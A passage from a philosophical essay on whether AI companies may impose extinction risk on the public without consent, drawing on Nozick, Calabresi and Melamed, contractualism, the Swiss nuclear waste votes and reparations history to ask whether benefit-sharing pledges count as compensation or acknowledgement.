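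These results have not held up well. Irene Blanken and colleagues (2014) failed three times to replicate findings from the Sachdeva study, using larger samples, and Jan Urban and colleagues (2019) failed three times to replicate the effect of green shopping. A review of 91 studies by Blanken and colleagues (2015) still found a small to moderate average effect of about 0.31 standard deviations. But journals prefer to publish positive results, and when Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott (2019) corrected the same evidence for this, their estimates ranged from roughly zero to 0.18, which would be hard to notice in any one person.

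There is less evidence about companies, but it is more relevant. Margaret Ormiston and Elaine Wong (2013) followed 49 large American firms and found that those with a better record of social responsibility went on to behave more irresponsibly. The pattern was stronger in firms whose chief executives cared more about appearing moral. The study is small and can't show that the good deeds caused the bad ones, since a firm that expects trouble may do good deeds in advance to protect its reputation. An AI company might use a pledge for the same purpose, even if the pledge didn't make anyone there feel freer to take risks.

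## Whether payment can replace consent

Even a perfectly calculated tax on risk would let a company impose risk on people who had not agreed to it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick pictured a person's rights as a boundary that others may cross with her consent. He then asked why anyone should forbid crossing it without consent if the person who crosses pays full compensation.

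### Fear, unfair prices and losses that money cannot cover

Nozick's best-known argument against letting payment replace consent is that it would cause fear. A man who hears that his neighbour slipped, broke an arm and collected $2,000 may think the neighbour lucky. But if a stranger tells him that he might break his arm next month and will pay him $2,000 if he does, the man will spend the month in dread. A system that permitted assaults as long as victims were compensated would frighten everyone, including people who were never attacked, and no particular attacker would owe them anything for their fear. Nozick therefore thinks the public has a reason to prohibit assaults. It has less reason to prohibit taking someone's car and compensating him fully, because few people would fear that.

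The argument from fear is weak in the case of AI. Nozick suspected that people who grew up among random attacks might learn to tolerate them, in which case fear would explain little. He also noticed that risky acts too small to frighten anyone individually can add up to a serious danger. This describes AI development fairly well, since each new model may add only a little to the risk. Nozick thought it would be too strict to ban every such act, but that choosing which ones to allow would take some central authority. The argument from fear therefore supports having a regulator more clearly than it supports banning any particular model.

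Full compensation also divides the gains unfairly. Suppose a firm would pay up to $500 for permission to expose a woman to a small risk, and she would agree for as little as $100. Any price in between would suit them both. If the firm may impose the risk and then pay full compensation, she gets $100 and the firm keeps the other $400. Nozick saw no reason why one side should get the whole gain. He called the price they would have negotiated "market compensation", and thought the best way to find it was to let them negotiate.

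On this argument, the earlier estimate of $10,000 per person for a 1 per cent risk is only a minimum payment, because it is roughly the least that people would accept. A company that could not pay this much could not offer a deal that people would accept, unless they would take less because they expected to benefit from AI. Nozick, discussing airport noise, asks whether the people who gain from an activity would pay enough to compensate the people it harms. AI might pass this test if patients and customers were counted as well as shareholders, but Nozick adds that those who gain should then actually pay.

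Nozick says least about the losses that matter most here, those that no sum can cover. A rule that allows injuries only if they are compensated never allows an injury that nobody can compensate for. Taken strictly, this would forbid driving, because drivers sometimes kill people. Nozick's partial solution is to let people sell their claims in advance. Suppose a man's estate would receive $1 million if a certain activity killed him, and the chance of that is 1 per cent. An investor might buy the claim from him for a little under $10,000. He can spend the money while he is alive, and the investor collects if the activity kills him. But nobody would buy a claim that came due only if everyone died, because the investor has to be alive to collect.

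Nozick also asked why society doesn't forbid every crossing made without the owner's consent. He answered that asking is sometimes impossible or far too expensive. The victim may be in a monastery under a vow of silence, or nobody may know who the victim will be. The cabin's owner, away for the winter, is a similar case. In such cases, it may be permissible to go ahead and pay afterwards if the benefits are great and the act does not cause fear.

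Nozick's exception expressly leaves out cases where the only obstacle is the victim's refusal. This would be a problem for an AI company that claimed the exception because it can't negotiate with 8.2 billion people. The company knows exactly who is at risk, and hundreds of millions of people use its industry's products every week, so the real difficulty is that some of them would say no.

### Rights to buy and rights to take

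Calabresi and Melamed sorted legal protections into three kinds. Under a property rule, anyone who wants a thing must buy it from its owner at a price the owner accepts, as with a house. Under a liability rule, someone may take or destroy the thing without the owner's consent if they pay a value set by a court or other public body, as when a government takes land for a road. An inalienable right can't be sold even by a willing owner, which is why people can't sell themselves into slavery.

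Calabresi and Melamed defend liability rules, which require compensation instead of consent, mainly because bargaining can fail. Suppose 100,000 townspeople would each pay $100 for a park, which makes it worth $10 million. The land belongs to 1,000 people who each value their plot at $8,000, or $8 million in all. Everybody could gain from a sale, but each owner has a reason to hold out for more of the $2 million surplus, so the sale may collapse. Compulsory purchase solves this. Accidents raise the same problem, since a driver can't negotiate with every pedestrian he might hit. A property rule against AI risk, which would require everyone's consent, would be much harder to work with than in either case, because any one of 8.2 billion people could stop the project.

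The law protects life differently depending on the threat. A murderer can't simply pay his victim's family the value of her life. Calabresi and Melamed explain that if thieves had to pay only for what they took, theft would turn a property rule, which requires the owner's consent, into a liability rule, which requires only compensation. The law therefore adds a punishment. In most countries, a victim's consent doesn't excuse a killer either, so the right to life is inalienable in that respect. But if a careless driver kills someone, his insurer usually pays her family, and nobody expects him to have obtained her consent beforehand.

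An AI catastrophe would probably be an accident, which seems to put it under a liability rule, where whoever causes harm must compensate the victims. But nobody could collect compensation after extinction, so in practice the rule would permit taking lives without paying for them. A property rule would instead require each person's consent. The workable substitute for that is probably a public body that can refuse permission on everyone's behalf, as the law refuses it to drunk drivers.

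If that body refused, the company might ask to be paid for its losses. Calabresi and Melamed describe a rule under which neighbours may stop a polluter if they compensate him. Nozick thinks people who forbid an epileptic to drive should compensate him for the disadvantage, perhaps by covering his taxi fares, because driving is an ordinary part of life and he may never hurt anyone. He does not think residents owe anything to a factory owner whom they stop from using a dangerous but profitable process, and an AI company looks much more like the factory owner than the driver.

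### A village offered money

Money can also make people less willing to accept a risk. In 1993 the Swiss government was looking for a place to bury low- and intermediate-level nuclear waste, and one candidate was the village of Wolfenschiessen in the canton of Nidwalden. *The Cost of Price Incentives* (Frey and Oberholzer-Gee, 1997) reports a survey of 305 residents, of whom 50.8 per cent said they would accept the site. The interviewers then repeated the question, adding that parliament would pay every resident between $2,175 and $6,525 a year, and support fell to 24.6 per cent. They offered a larger sum to those who had refused, and only one person changed their mind. In a second survey, of 206 people, support fell from 41.0 to 27.4 per cent, according to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013).

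Frey and Oberholzer-Gee were testing a claim by Richard Titmuss, who argued in 1970 that paying blood donors weakens their sense of civic duty. They argue that residents who had thought of hosting the waste as a duty stopped thinking so when someone offered to buy their agreement. A large offer may instead have made the site sound more dangerous, though few residents said they saw such a link.

The villagers behaved differently when the offer was real. In 1994 the waste agency agreed to pay the village 3.5 million francs a year for forty years, and to supply the canton's electricity company with free power worth about the same, according to Année politique suisse's *Autorisation d'un dépôt pour déchets faiblement et moyennement radioactifs*. According to *Swiss underground L/ILW repository at Wellenberg*, 63 per cent of the village voted to host the company that would build and run the site.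 The vote is hard to compare with the interviews because the money went to the village instead of to individuals, but it is better evidence because it had real consequences.

Later research is also mixed. *Nuclear waste in my backyard* (Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues, 2022), a randomised choice experiment, found that economic incentives made people less inclined to benefit from nuclear power while leaving the waste to others. *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance* (gfs.bern, 2024), a survey for the Swiss waste agency, found majorities willing to have a site in their own area, although only a minority expected economic benefits for the host region. Clear majorities trusted experts to solve the technical problem and the authorities to carry out the solution. Trust may therefore matter more than payment, though the agency had an interest in that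 finding.

Nuclear waste already exists and has to go somewhere, so a Swiss citizen might feel a duty to take it. A farmer in Kenya seems unlikely to feel a duty to bear the risk of an American company's AI models, so a payment would destroy less goodwill, though he might still feel that the company was bribing him.

The later votes in Nidwalden are more instructive for AI than the survey. The canton had to grant the mining concession, and in June 1995, 52.5 per cent of its voters refused, although the village, which had been promised most of the money, was in favour. In 2002, 57.5 per cent refused a smaller test project, while the village, which stood to gain financially, was again in favour, Nuclear Engineering International reported. A dividend for Americans could likewise win a majority in the United States for a risk that falls on people everywhere.

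Hans Issler, the waste agency's president, wanted parliament to abolish the cantons' veto. According to Swissinfo, he and the industry were upset that 28,000 voters could decide the matter for the whole country. Their complaint was reasonable, since every Swiss household that used nuclear power had helped to produce the waste. Parliament later removed the veto. When Nidwalden voted again, nearly 80 per cent opposed the site, but according to World Nuclear News' *Local voters in favour of new Swiss plant*, the canton could no longer block it by voting.

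### Driving and flying

Drivers and airlines endanger people who never agreed to it, and hardly anyone thinks they should stop until everyone consents. The World Health Organization estimates that road crashes kill about 1.19 million people a year. At that rate, an average person has roughly a 1 in 100 chance of dying in a road crash over a seventy-year life, which is as large as the baseline Jones uses for AI. Anyone who tolerates cars but objects to AI therefore needs a reason other than the size of the risk to each person.

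Road risks are mutual. The legal philosopher Charles Fried suggested that people would agree to a pool in which each may impose normal risks of death on the others in return for accepting theirs. Robert Nozick thought that paying people explicitly for each risk would be fairer, but that keeping the accounts would be enormously costly. He also pointed out that the pool is unfair to children who die in it, because they never got to impose risks on others.

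In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a presumption that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others. If the right were absolute, nobody could drive or light a stove, so he allows exceptions. He considers it acceptable to expose a person to a risk if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. The risks do not have to be of the same kind. A woman who never drives still benefits from other people's driving, because her food arrives by lorry and an ambulance may one day save her life.

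An AI company could appeal to Hansson's criterion by arguing that the Kenyan farmer will get better medicine and cheaper expertise, and that the system therefore works to his advantage. This might turn out to be true, and a binding promise of a share would make it more likely, so benefit-sharing has a better role in meeting this condition than as a price for imposing the risk. But the criterion also requires the system to be equitable. The farmer cannot expose the company's founders to a comparable risk and has no influence over the danger to himself, while they stand to become some of the richest people alive.

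Road users also have institutions that AI mostly lacks. Legislatures set speed limits, require licences and insurance, and change the rules after people die. A country can learn from crashes that kill thousands of people a year, but nobody would be left to learn from a catastrophe that ended humanity. Some people also object to the risks of driving. More than half of those killed are pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and about nine in ten deaths happen in low- and middle-income countries. A farmer who walks along a dangerous road beside other people's cars has a complaint about that risk too, and being exposed to it doesn't entitle AI companies to impose another.

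### What each person could accept beforehand

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism holds that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. It compares people's complaints individually instead of adding them together. Philosophers disagree about whether to judge a complaint about risk by the person's prospects beforehand or by what happens to her.

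Johann Frick defends judging a policy by each person's prospects in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). In one case, a virus will kill a million children unless the government vaccinates them, and the government can make only one of two vaccines. One saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The other gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of surviving unharmed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Frick thinks the government may choose the riskier vaccine because it gives every child the better prospect, although about 1,000 of them will die.

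Sophia Reibetanz had argued against this approach in *Contractualism and Aggregation* (1998). She held that if we know a policy will kill somebody, we should give that person's complaint its full weight, even if we don't yet know who the person is. This is a serious objection to Frick's verdict on the vaccine. It has less force in the case of AI extinction, where either everyone dies or no one does, so we can't be certain that there will be a victim.

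Even if we judge AI risk by people's prospects, AI companies are not free to impose any risk they like. Suppose a catastrophe would kill everyone at once, good AI would cure diseases and add ten years to a life, and people care only about how many years they can expect to live.

| Person | Years left without AI | Years left if AI goes well | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dying patient who will get the cure | 2 | 12 | 83% |
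| Child who will get the cure | 75 | 85 | 12% |
| Child with an even chance of getting it | 75 | 80 on average | 6% |
| Child who will not get it | 75 | 75 | 0% |

If a child has an even chance of sharing in the benefits, guaranteeing that share doubles the risk worth taking for that child. But a child who gets nothing could reasonably reject any risk, however much the patient gains.

The comparison looks different if the choice is about when to release a system. Suppose that releasing it now carries a 5 per cent risk of extinction, and waiting ten years would cut the risk to 1 per cent. The patient would die during the wait, losing 9.4 expected years. A child who will get the cure either way would lose 3.5 expected years if the company went ahead now. Contractualism does not add up complaints, so one patient's complaint seems to outweigh those of a billion children. Some contractualists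 would reply that people have a stronger complaint about being endangered than about not being rescued. Even so, a theory in which the number of children makes no difference is poorly suited to judging a danger to everybody.

Frick also restricts his view. A lottery that picked a few people for fatal medical experiments might improve everyone's prospects beforehand, but scientists would eventually have to seize a particular person and kill her. He therefore requires each step of a policy to be justifiable to every person when that step is taken. For an AI company, this would mean that a good argument for starting to train a model does not by itself justify continuing once tests have shown that the model is dangerous.

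The racing argument fits contractualism up to a point. If a careful firm's entry cuts the total risk from 10 per cent to 7 per cent, everyone has a reason to accept it. But contractualists judge principles, and the principle here would allow any firm to build if it believes it is the careful one. Its rivals believe the same of themselves, so the principle would license the whole race, and people could reasonably reject it in favour of a rule that bound every firm. Having a reason to accept something is also different from accepting it, and the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin remarked that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all".

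### Who could agree for everyone

If 8.2 billion people can't each have a veto, perhaps a government can decide for them. Governments already do this for smaller risks. Under the American nuclear regulator's safety goals, a reactor should add no more than 0.1 per cent to its neighbours' risk of accidental death, or about 1 in 2 million a year. The neighbours don't individually consent, but they can vote and go to court. A 1 per cent chance of extinction spread over ten years would be about 1 in 1,000 a year, which is about 2,000 times the reactor limit.

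A majority's right to decide is weaker when the decision could be final. A voter who loses an election accepts the result partly because she can try again at the next one, which she could not do after extinction. Children can't vote, and foreigners can't vote in the countries where the main AI companies are based. A treaty would cover more people, but many of the governments that signed it would not have been freely elected. A treaty would still be a much better substitute for consent than a company's own judgement, since it could bind every AI developer, removing the excuse that someone else would build the technology anyway.

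States may also lack the right to accept some risks. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to reduce the threat of extinction from AI. They rely on the right to life in human rights law and on the precautionary principle, under which governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay preventing serious and irreversible harm. If they are right, a government that accepted shares in an AI company in return for leaving it alone would break a duty to its own people, however it used the dividends.

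Druzin and colleagues rely on the precautionary principle, but they acknowledge that lawyers still disagree about what it requires. Their step from a duty to protect life to a duty to regulate a danger that some experts doubt exists is also a considerable stretch. Their complaint that existing rules ignore extinction has become less accurate, since companies that sign the EU's code of practice for the most capable models, published in July 2025, are asked to assess the risk of losing control of a model. But a duty to reduce a risk does not determine how much risk a government may accept for its citizens, which it would need to know to consent for them.

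Opinion polls suggest that the public would refuse consent. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. Sixty-four per cent thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it was provably safe and controllable, or should never build it, while 5 per cent favoured fast development without regulation. In early 2025, a YouGov poll for another campaign group, ControlAI, found that 60 per cent of British adults supported a ban on AI smarter than humans.

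Both sponsors wanted restrictions, and the wording of a question strongly affects the answers. In the Verasight poll that offered Americans a list of policies, fewer than a fifth chose banning AI. People may say they oppose superhuman AI and then vote for a politician who promises to build it first. The polls still make it hard for a company to claim that the public has silently agreed, though they don't amount to a formal refusal.

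In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute also published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely, and "strong public buy-in". The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among the signatories. The statement does not specify how to measure public support or whose support would count. In Nidwalden, it was clear who the voters were and what the question was. The voters refused twice, and parliament then took away their veto.

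## Payment without acknowledgement

A company that can't ask everyone beforehand can still admit afterwards that it put them at risk and owes them for it. Without that admission, its payment would be like the hiker's unsigned envelope of cash. Most philosophers who write about reparation go further and hold that no sum of money repairs a wrong without an admission.

### What repair requires besides money

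In *The Morality of Reparation* (1972), the philosopher Bernard Boxill gives a case in which Dick steals Tom's bicycle. According to a summary from Oxford University Press, Boxill thinks that Dick owes Tom the bicycle and also "a concession of error". In a variation, Dick gives the stolen bicycle to Harry. Harry may be blameless and, unlike Dick, doesn't have to admit to a theft, but he must still return the bicycle and acknowledge that it belongs to Tom.

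Boxill also separates reparation from compensation, a word he uses more narrowly than most people. Pomona College's *Reparations for Slavery* (2019) explains that, for him, compensation looks forward, for example by making up for poor schooling so that people can compete fairly, while reparation makes up for a past injustice. Most of what AI companies offer would be compensation in this sense, since it is meant to help people through future economic changes.

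Margaret Urban Walker, an American philosopher, holds that a serious wrong also damages the victim's confidence that other people share her standards and her trust that they will keep to them. A payment can't restore that trust at once, but it can give her reason to hope for better treatment if the payer makes clear that he did wrong and intends to put it right. His later conduct can destroy that hope. Argentina gave government bonds worth more than $200,000 to families of people who disappeared under its military dictatorship. When it defaulted on its debts in 2001, it stopped paying these families along with its other bondholders, and resumed only some months later. The state had given them the bonds because it had taken their relatives, but for those months it treated them as investors. People repaid in AI companies' shares could end up in a similar position.

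According to a review of *Making Amends* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Linda Radzik thinks a wrongdoer must become trustworthy, withdraw the insulting message that the victim is not an equal, and repair the harm. Money mainly helps repair the harm. It may not withdraw the insult, and a wrongdoer who finds that he can easily afford to pay may become less trustworthy.

Hayenhjelm's *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks* takes the most favourable view of money, arguing that a payment can be an apology without words. In one of her examples, the Bullingdon Club, an Oxford dining society, was known for wrecking restaurants and then paying generously for the damage. The club did this year after year, so its payments were not a sign of regret. In her other example, a child breaks an antique gramophone he knew not to touch and offers the owner his whole seashell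 collection. The shells don't cover the damage, but most owners would recognise an apology. Hayenhjelm suggests that a payment is more apologetic when it is generous, when it takes real effort or sacrifice from the payer, and when it responds to what the victim lost.

She tests payments against five things that the philosopher Kathleen Gill expects of an apology: admitting that the incident happened, admitting that it was inappropriate, admitting responsibility for it, expressing regret, and intending not to do it again. Someone who pays without apologizing admits only that the incident happened and that they are responsible for it.

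Hayenhjelm concludes that a payment promised before any harm can only be unapologetic, which seems to rule out apologetic AI pledges. But she separates exposing people to a new risk from injuring some of them later, and thinks that a payer can make amends for the exposure even if nobody is hurt. An AI company could apologise for the years in which it has already exposed people to the risk of a catastrophe, though it can't sincerely apologise for a catastrophe that it is still risking.

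### Two governments that paid

After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the United States forced about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them American citizens, into camps. In 1948 Congress agreed to pay for property they had lost. The government eventually paid about $37 million on claims of about $148 million, and did not apologise. Former internees and their children spent decades campaigning for something more.

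In the Civil Liberties Act of 1988, Congress apologised on behalf of the nation for the internment of Japanese Americans and attributed it to "racial prejudice, wartime hysteria, and a failure of political leadership". The Act granted $20,000 to every internee still alive when it passed. Payments began in October 1990, starting with the oldest, and each recipient got a letter of apology from President George H. W. Bush. About 82,000 people received some $1.6 billion in total. A farmer who had lost his land received the same sum as someone born in a camp, so the payments were not based on individual losses.

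Before and during the Second World War, Japan's military kept women from Korea, the Philippines, Taiwan and elsewhere, many of them by force or deception, in brothels for its soldiers. In 1995 the Japanese government set up the Asian Women's Fund, which offered survivors in those three places 2 million yen each from donations by members of the public. The government paid for medical and welfare support worth another 3 million yen per survivor in South Korea or Taiwan and 1.2 million in the Philippines. A Korean survivor could receive roughly $40,000, about twice the American payment. The prime minister also sent a letter of apology that acknowledged Japan's moral responsibility, but the government maintained that treaties had settled all legal claims.

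Many survivors refused the fund's money. South Korea had registered about 200 survivors, and the fund paid 61 women there. It also paid 13 in Taiwan and 211 in the Philippines. Those who refused wanted the Japanese state to accept legal responsibility, and saw the citizens' donations as charity that let the state avoid it.

The two cases do not prove that an admission matters more than the sum. Being held in a military brothel is a different wrong from being held in a camp, and Korean campaigners pressured women to refuse the fund's money. South Korea's government also paid a comparable sum to survivors who had not taken it, so refusing cost them little. In 2015 Japan agreed to provide 1 billion yen from its state budget, and about three quarters of the Korean survivors then alive accepted payments from it, although others were angry that the two governments had not consulted them. This suggests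 that the source of the money mattered.

AI pledges resemble the Asian Women's Fund more than the Civil Liberties Act, because a separate body hands out the money and its founders present the money as a benefit to the public. But Japan's prime minister at least apologised to the women for what had happened to them.

### Settlements that admit nothing

Companies have a good legal reason to pay without admitting anything, since the next claimant could use the admission in court. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, without admitting liability. The authors still knew what the money was for, because their complaint and a judge's rulings had set out what Anthropic had done. A charitable pledge comes with no complaint setting out what the company did.

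Some judges have disliked such settlements. In 2011 Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, refused to approve a $285 million settlement between Citigroup and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Citigroup had neither admitted nor denied the regulator's allegations, and he said he could not judge whether the deal was fair without established facts. An appeals court overruled him in 2014, holding that parties may settle to avoid finding out who was right. That reasoning makes sense for a dispute between a regulator and a bank, but it suits imposed risk less well, because the people at risk are not parties to any settlement and have not agreed to leave the facts unestablished.

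Governments did something similar in climate negotiations. Poor countries wanted the 2015 Paris Agreement to deal with damage they could no longer prevent, such as land lost to the sea. The agreement has an article on this, but rich countries, led by the United States, insisted on a sentence in the accompanying decision stating that the article "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation". They might not have signed without that sentence.

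The 2015 decision adopting the Paris Agreement said that the agreement's article on loss and damage provides no basis for liability or compensation. Countries agreed in 2022 to create a loss and damage fund, and by the end of the 2023 climate summit they had pledged about $700 million. A widely cited estimate puts developing countries' losses at $290 billion to $580 billion a year by 2030. Since no country had accepted that it owed anything, none could be behind on its payments. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that states that breach their climate obligations may owe full reparation, so the 2015 decision did not abolish the debt, but it helped governments avoid discussing it for ten years. If AI companies offered a generous fund on condition that nobody called it compensation, the public would find it just as hard to ask for more.

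Lawmakers could make it legally safer for AI companies to acknowledge the risks they impose. Many American states stop courts from using a doctor's expression of sympathy as evidence against the doctor, though most of these laws do not protect an admission of fault. A similar law for AI could let a company say that it had exposed the public to a risk without giving claimants evidence against it. This would remove the strongest excuse for silence, but legislators would have to avoid shielding negligent companies.

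### Experiments with apologies

In *Is Compensation Enough?* (2007), the psychologists Tyler Okimoto and Tom Tyler tested whether money satisfies people who have been treated unfairly by accident. In four experiments, participants reacted to receiving money from a group that showed varying degrees of concern for them as members. Each time, they felt more favourable towards the group when concern accompanied the money. The unfairness was unintended, so participants had no culprit to punish, but they still wanted more than money. Real victims of grave wrongs might react more strongly, or quite differently.

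Johannes Abeler and colleagues (2010) studied a firm that sold goods on eBay and asked customers to withdraw neutral or negative ratings. The firm offered some customers an apology and others €2.50 or €5. Of those who received an apology, 45 per cent withdrew their rating, compared with fewer than a quarter of those offered money. The apology was a short standard message that cost the firm nothing.

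A much larger study found the reverse. Basil Halperin, Benjamin Ho and colleagues (2022) worked with Uber to study 1.5 million passengers whose rides had arrived late. Some received an apology, some a $5 coupon and some both. The coupon did the most to bring passengers back. Apologies alone did little, and could be worse than no apology if Uber sent them repeatedly or promised to do better.

None of these losses was larger than a small inconvenience or an unfair share of a payment, so the experiments can't show how people would react to a risk of extinction. Still, the Uber result suggests that a company that apologises with every new model, and then releases another, might annoy people more than one that never apologises.

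### What the pledges say

The companies and their advocates explain their pledges in public documents, which readers can check for an admission that anyone has imposed a risk or owes something for it.

| Pledge | Main reason given | Where danger comes in | Admits a debt for imposed risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's account of its structure | AI should benefit all of humanity | Only through the committee that oversees safety | No |
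| Taylor's $25 billion commitment | Health and AI resilience | As something for grants to reduce | No |
| Windfall clause | Jobs, inequality, stability and good norms | Humanity will have borne the risk | Almost |
| Anthropic founders' pledge | Economic disruption | As a separate subject in the same essay | No |

OpenAI presents the foundation's stake as a way of "aligning long-term incentives around impact and growth". Taylor does mention risk when he announces the foundation's first commitment, comparing AI resilience to the cybersecurity industry that grew up around the internet to protect banks, hospitals and power grids. The comparison makes the danger sound external, like hackers, although part of it comes from OpenAI's own models.

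The windfall clause comes closest to an admission. The conference paper by O'Keefe and colleagues defines the donation as money to benefit humanity "with particular attention towards mitigating any downsides" of the AI that earned it. A firm that signed such a clause would at least accept some connection between its profits and the harm its products do. But the researchers were only proposing a contract, so they could not admit anything on a company's behalf.

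Anthropic warns about catastrophe more than its competitors do, but it rarely connects those warnings to its pledges. Fortune reports that its founders see philanthropy as part of how the company should be run. Daniela Amodei, a co-founder, spoke of its fellowship programme as a donor would speak of a gift, describing it as a good idea that others could build on and hoping to repeat it "even better". According to Mowshowitz, the company's share prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down the danger considerably. A passive sentence can describe a risk without naming anyone who creates it.

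Some people at these companies may feel they owe a debt without saying so publicly, since lawyers vet prospectuses and announcements of charitable gifts rarely admit fault. But an unstated sense of debt doesn't help the people it concerns, because they can't judge whether a payment matches it.

### Whether publishing a risk estimate is an admission

AI companies could answer that they have been unusually open. In 2023 Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In September 2025 Amodei put the chance that things would go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. This openness deserves credit, since tobacco executives spent decades denying a danger their own scientists had found.

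A public warning about AI risk is still less than an acknowledgement. Suppose a landlord installs a cheap boiler and puts up a notice that such boilers have a 1 per cent chance of exploding. The notice is true, and tenants who are able to move out can use it. But he hasn't accepted that he should have asked them, or that he owes them anything for living above the boiler. He might even cite the notice to argue that they stayed at their own risk. Nobody can move away from a risk of human extinction, so a warning about it is less useful to the public than the notice is to the tenants.

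The estimates also describe the risk from AI in general, while Gill's list requires a company to accept responsibility for something it has done. A real acknowledgement would include the part of the risk that comes from the company's own systems. In the earlier invented example, the careful firm would tell the public that its models add 2 percentage points to everyone's chance of being killed, that nobody agreed to this, and that it therefore owes them something. The number would be uncertain, but the firm could make the last two statements without calculating anything.

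### Whose debt it is

A company's payment may leave its leaders with something to answer for. The internment is again an example. Earl Warren, later Chief Justice of the United States, pressed for the removal of Japanese Americans when he was California's attorney general. He wrote in memoirs published in 1977, after his death, that he deeply regretted it, but his regret did not compensate anyone. When the United States paid the survivors in 1990, taxpayers who had not been born in 1942 settled the nation's debt to them. Their payment could not count as Warren's amends.

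Anthropic's fund shows how little of a corporate payment comes from the people who make the decisions. Shareholders bear the cost in proportion to their holdings. Each of the seven founders owns about 1.4 per cent of the company, so the $70 billion fund costs each of them roughly $1 billion. Together they bear about a tenth of the cost, and investors and employees bear the rest.

This does not make the fund an improper way to pay the company's debt. Shareholders profit from the risk, and Boxill's example of Harry shows why people may owe such proceeds to someone else even if they are not to blame. Harry would have to return the bicycle even if he had bought it from Dick in good faith, so shareholders may still owe their profits even if they read the risk factors and paid full price for their shares.

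The founders' own pledge more plausibly answers for a personal remainder. Hayenhjelm finds it troubling when someone commits a wrong and then takes great privileges for himself, and she suggests that giving up gains one would otherwise have enjoyed is connected to sincere regret. A founder who fulfilled the pledge would be giving up such gains, but he would still have billions left, so his case is quite unlike that of the child with the seashells. Dustin Moskovitz gave a more relevant reason for moving his Anthropic stake into a nonprofit, which was to avoid profiting from it himself.

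A founder who gives because he likes medical research has not made amends for endangering anyone, just as a man who sends his sister money for her birthday has not repaid a loan from her. To make amends, the founder would have to give because he had endangered people, and tell them so. He would also be setting his own penalty, which was Walzer's complaint about the leader who suffers in private.

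### Amends while the building continues

For an AI company, the hardest item on Gill's list to meet is the intention to refrain from similar acts. If a firm pays for the risk from one model while it trains a more dangerous one, its payments start to look like the Bullingdon Club's. This is a real danger. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company won't slow down unless the whole industry does, and that its central plan is to have AI improve AI.

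Hayenhjelm describes how people can sincerely regret imposing a risk without stopping the activity that creates it. Suppose everyone has agreed to build a nuclear power station, and some people have to live next to it. The others can regret exposing those neighbours without regretting the power station, as long as they mean the burden to be an exception and avoid imposing further risks on the same people. AI meets neither condition, because the public has not agreed to the project and every new model exposes the same 8 billion people again.

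Armies have sometimes compensated civilians while continuing to fight. In Iraq and Afghanistan, American forces gave the families of civilians they had killed condolence payments, usually of up to $2,500 for a death. They described the money as an expression of sympathy and admitted no fault. Many families needed it, but they also knew that the same forces might bomb the next village. In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal restricted air strikes on Afghan homes, which left his own troops less protected. The restriction was probably closer to amends than the payments were, because it showed that commanders would accept more danger to their troops to avoid repeating the harm.

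An AI company in a race could do something similar. It could not honestly promise to stop imposing risk, but it could stop doing things that the racing argument does not require, or give outsiders the power to halt a release. Amodei believes that the pace of development creates some of the danger. He could sincerely regret that danger and act on the regret while still believing that Anthropic has to keep building. Full amends would have to wait until the company had stopped endangering people.

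### Two objections

One objection is that philosophers care about acknowledgement more than the people who are paid do. An apology doesn't feed a poor family, and a company could use a moving one to pay less. The Uber passengers preferred the coupon, and most of the women who took the Asian Women's Fund's money lived in the Philippines, where many survivors were poor and the government offered no substitute. Outsiders shouldn't tell a woman in that position that she should have held out for a better-worded apology.

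But some poor people do refuse. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million to the Sioux for the Black Hills, which the United States had taken illegally in the 1870s. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land, even though the award has grown to well over $1 billion and their reservations are among the poorest places in the country. The objection is strongest for losses that money can replace. When money can't replace a loss, people seem to care more about what the payer admits, and a risk to everyone's life belongs in that category.

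The other objection is that a justified act needs no apology. Hayenhjelm cites the philosopher Gerald Gaus, who argued that compensation can restore the moral balance only when the infringement was justified. If so, money is enough from an AI company with a sound argument for racing. Demanding an apology as well might produce an insincere one. Public Seminar, drawing on the legal scholar Roy Brooks, describes a genuine apology as one in which the wrongdoer confesses the deed, admits it was unjust, repents and asks for forgiveness. An executive who believes he was right to build AI, and would do it again, can't truthfully say all that.

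This objection is correct about apology, but it is not a reason for silence. Harry had done nothing wrong either, and he still had to acknowledge that the bicycle was Tom's. A company that believes the racing argument could likewise say, without contradicting its defence, that its systems endanger people who never agreed to the risk, that it thinks building them was right, and that it owes those people something. If the racing argument is mistaken, the company owes them an apology as well.
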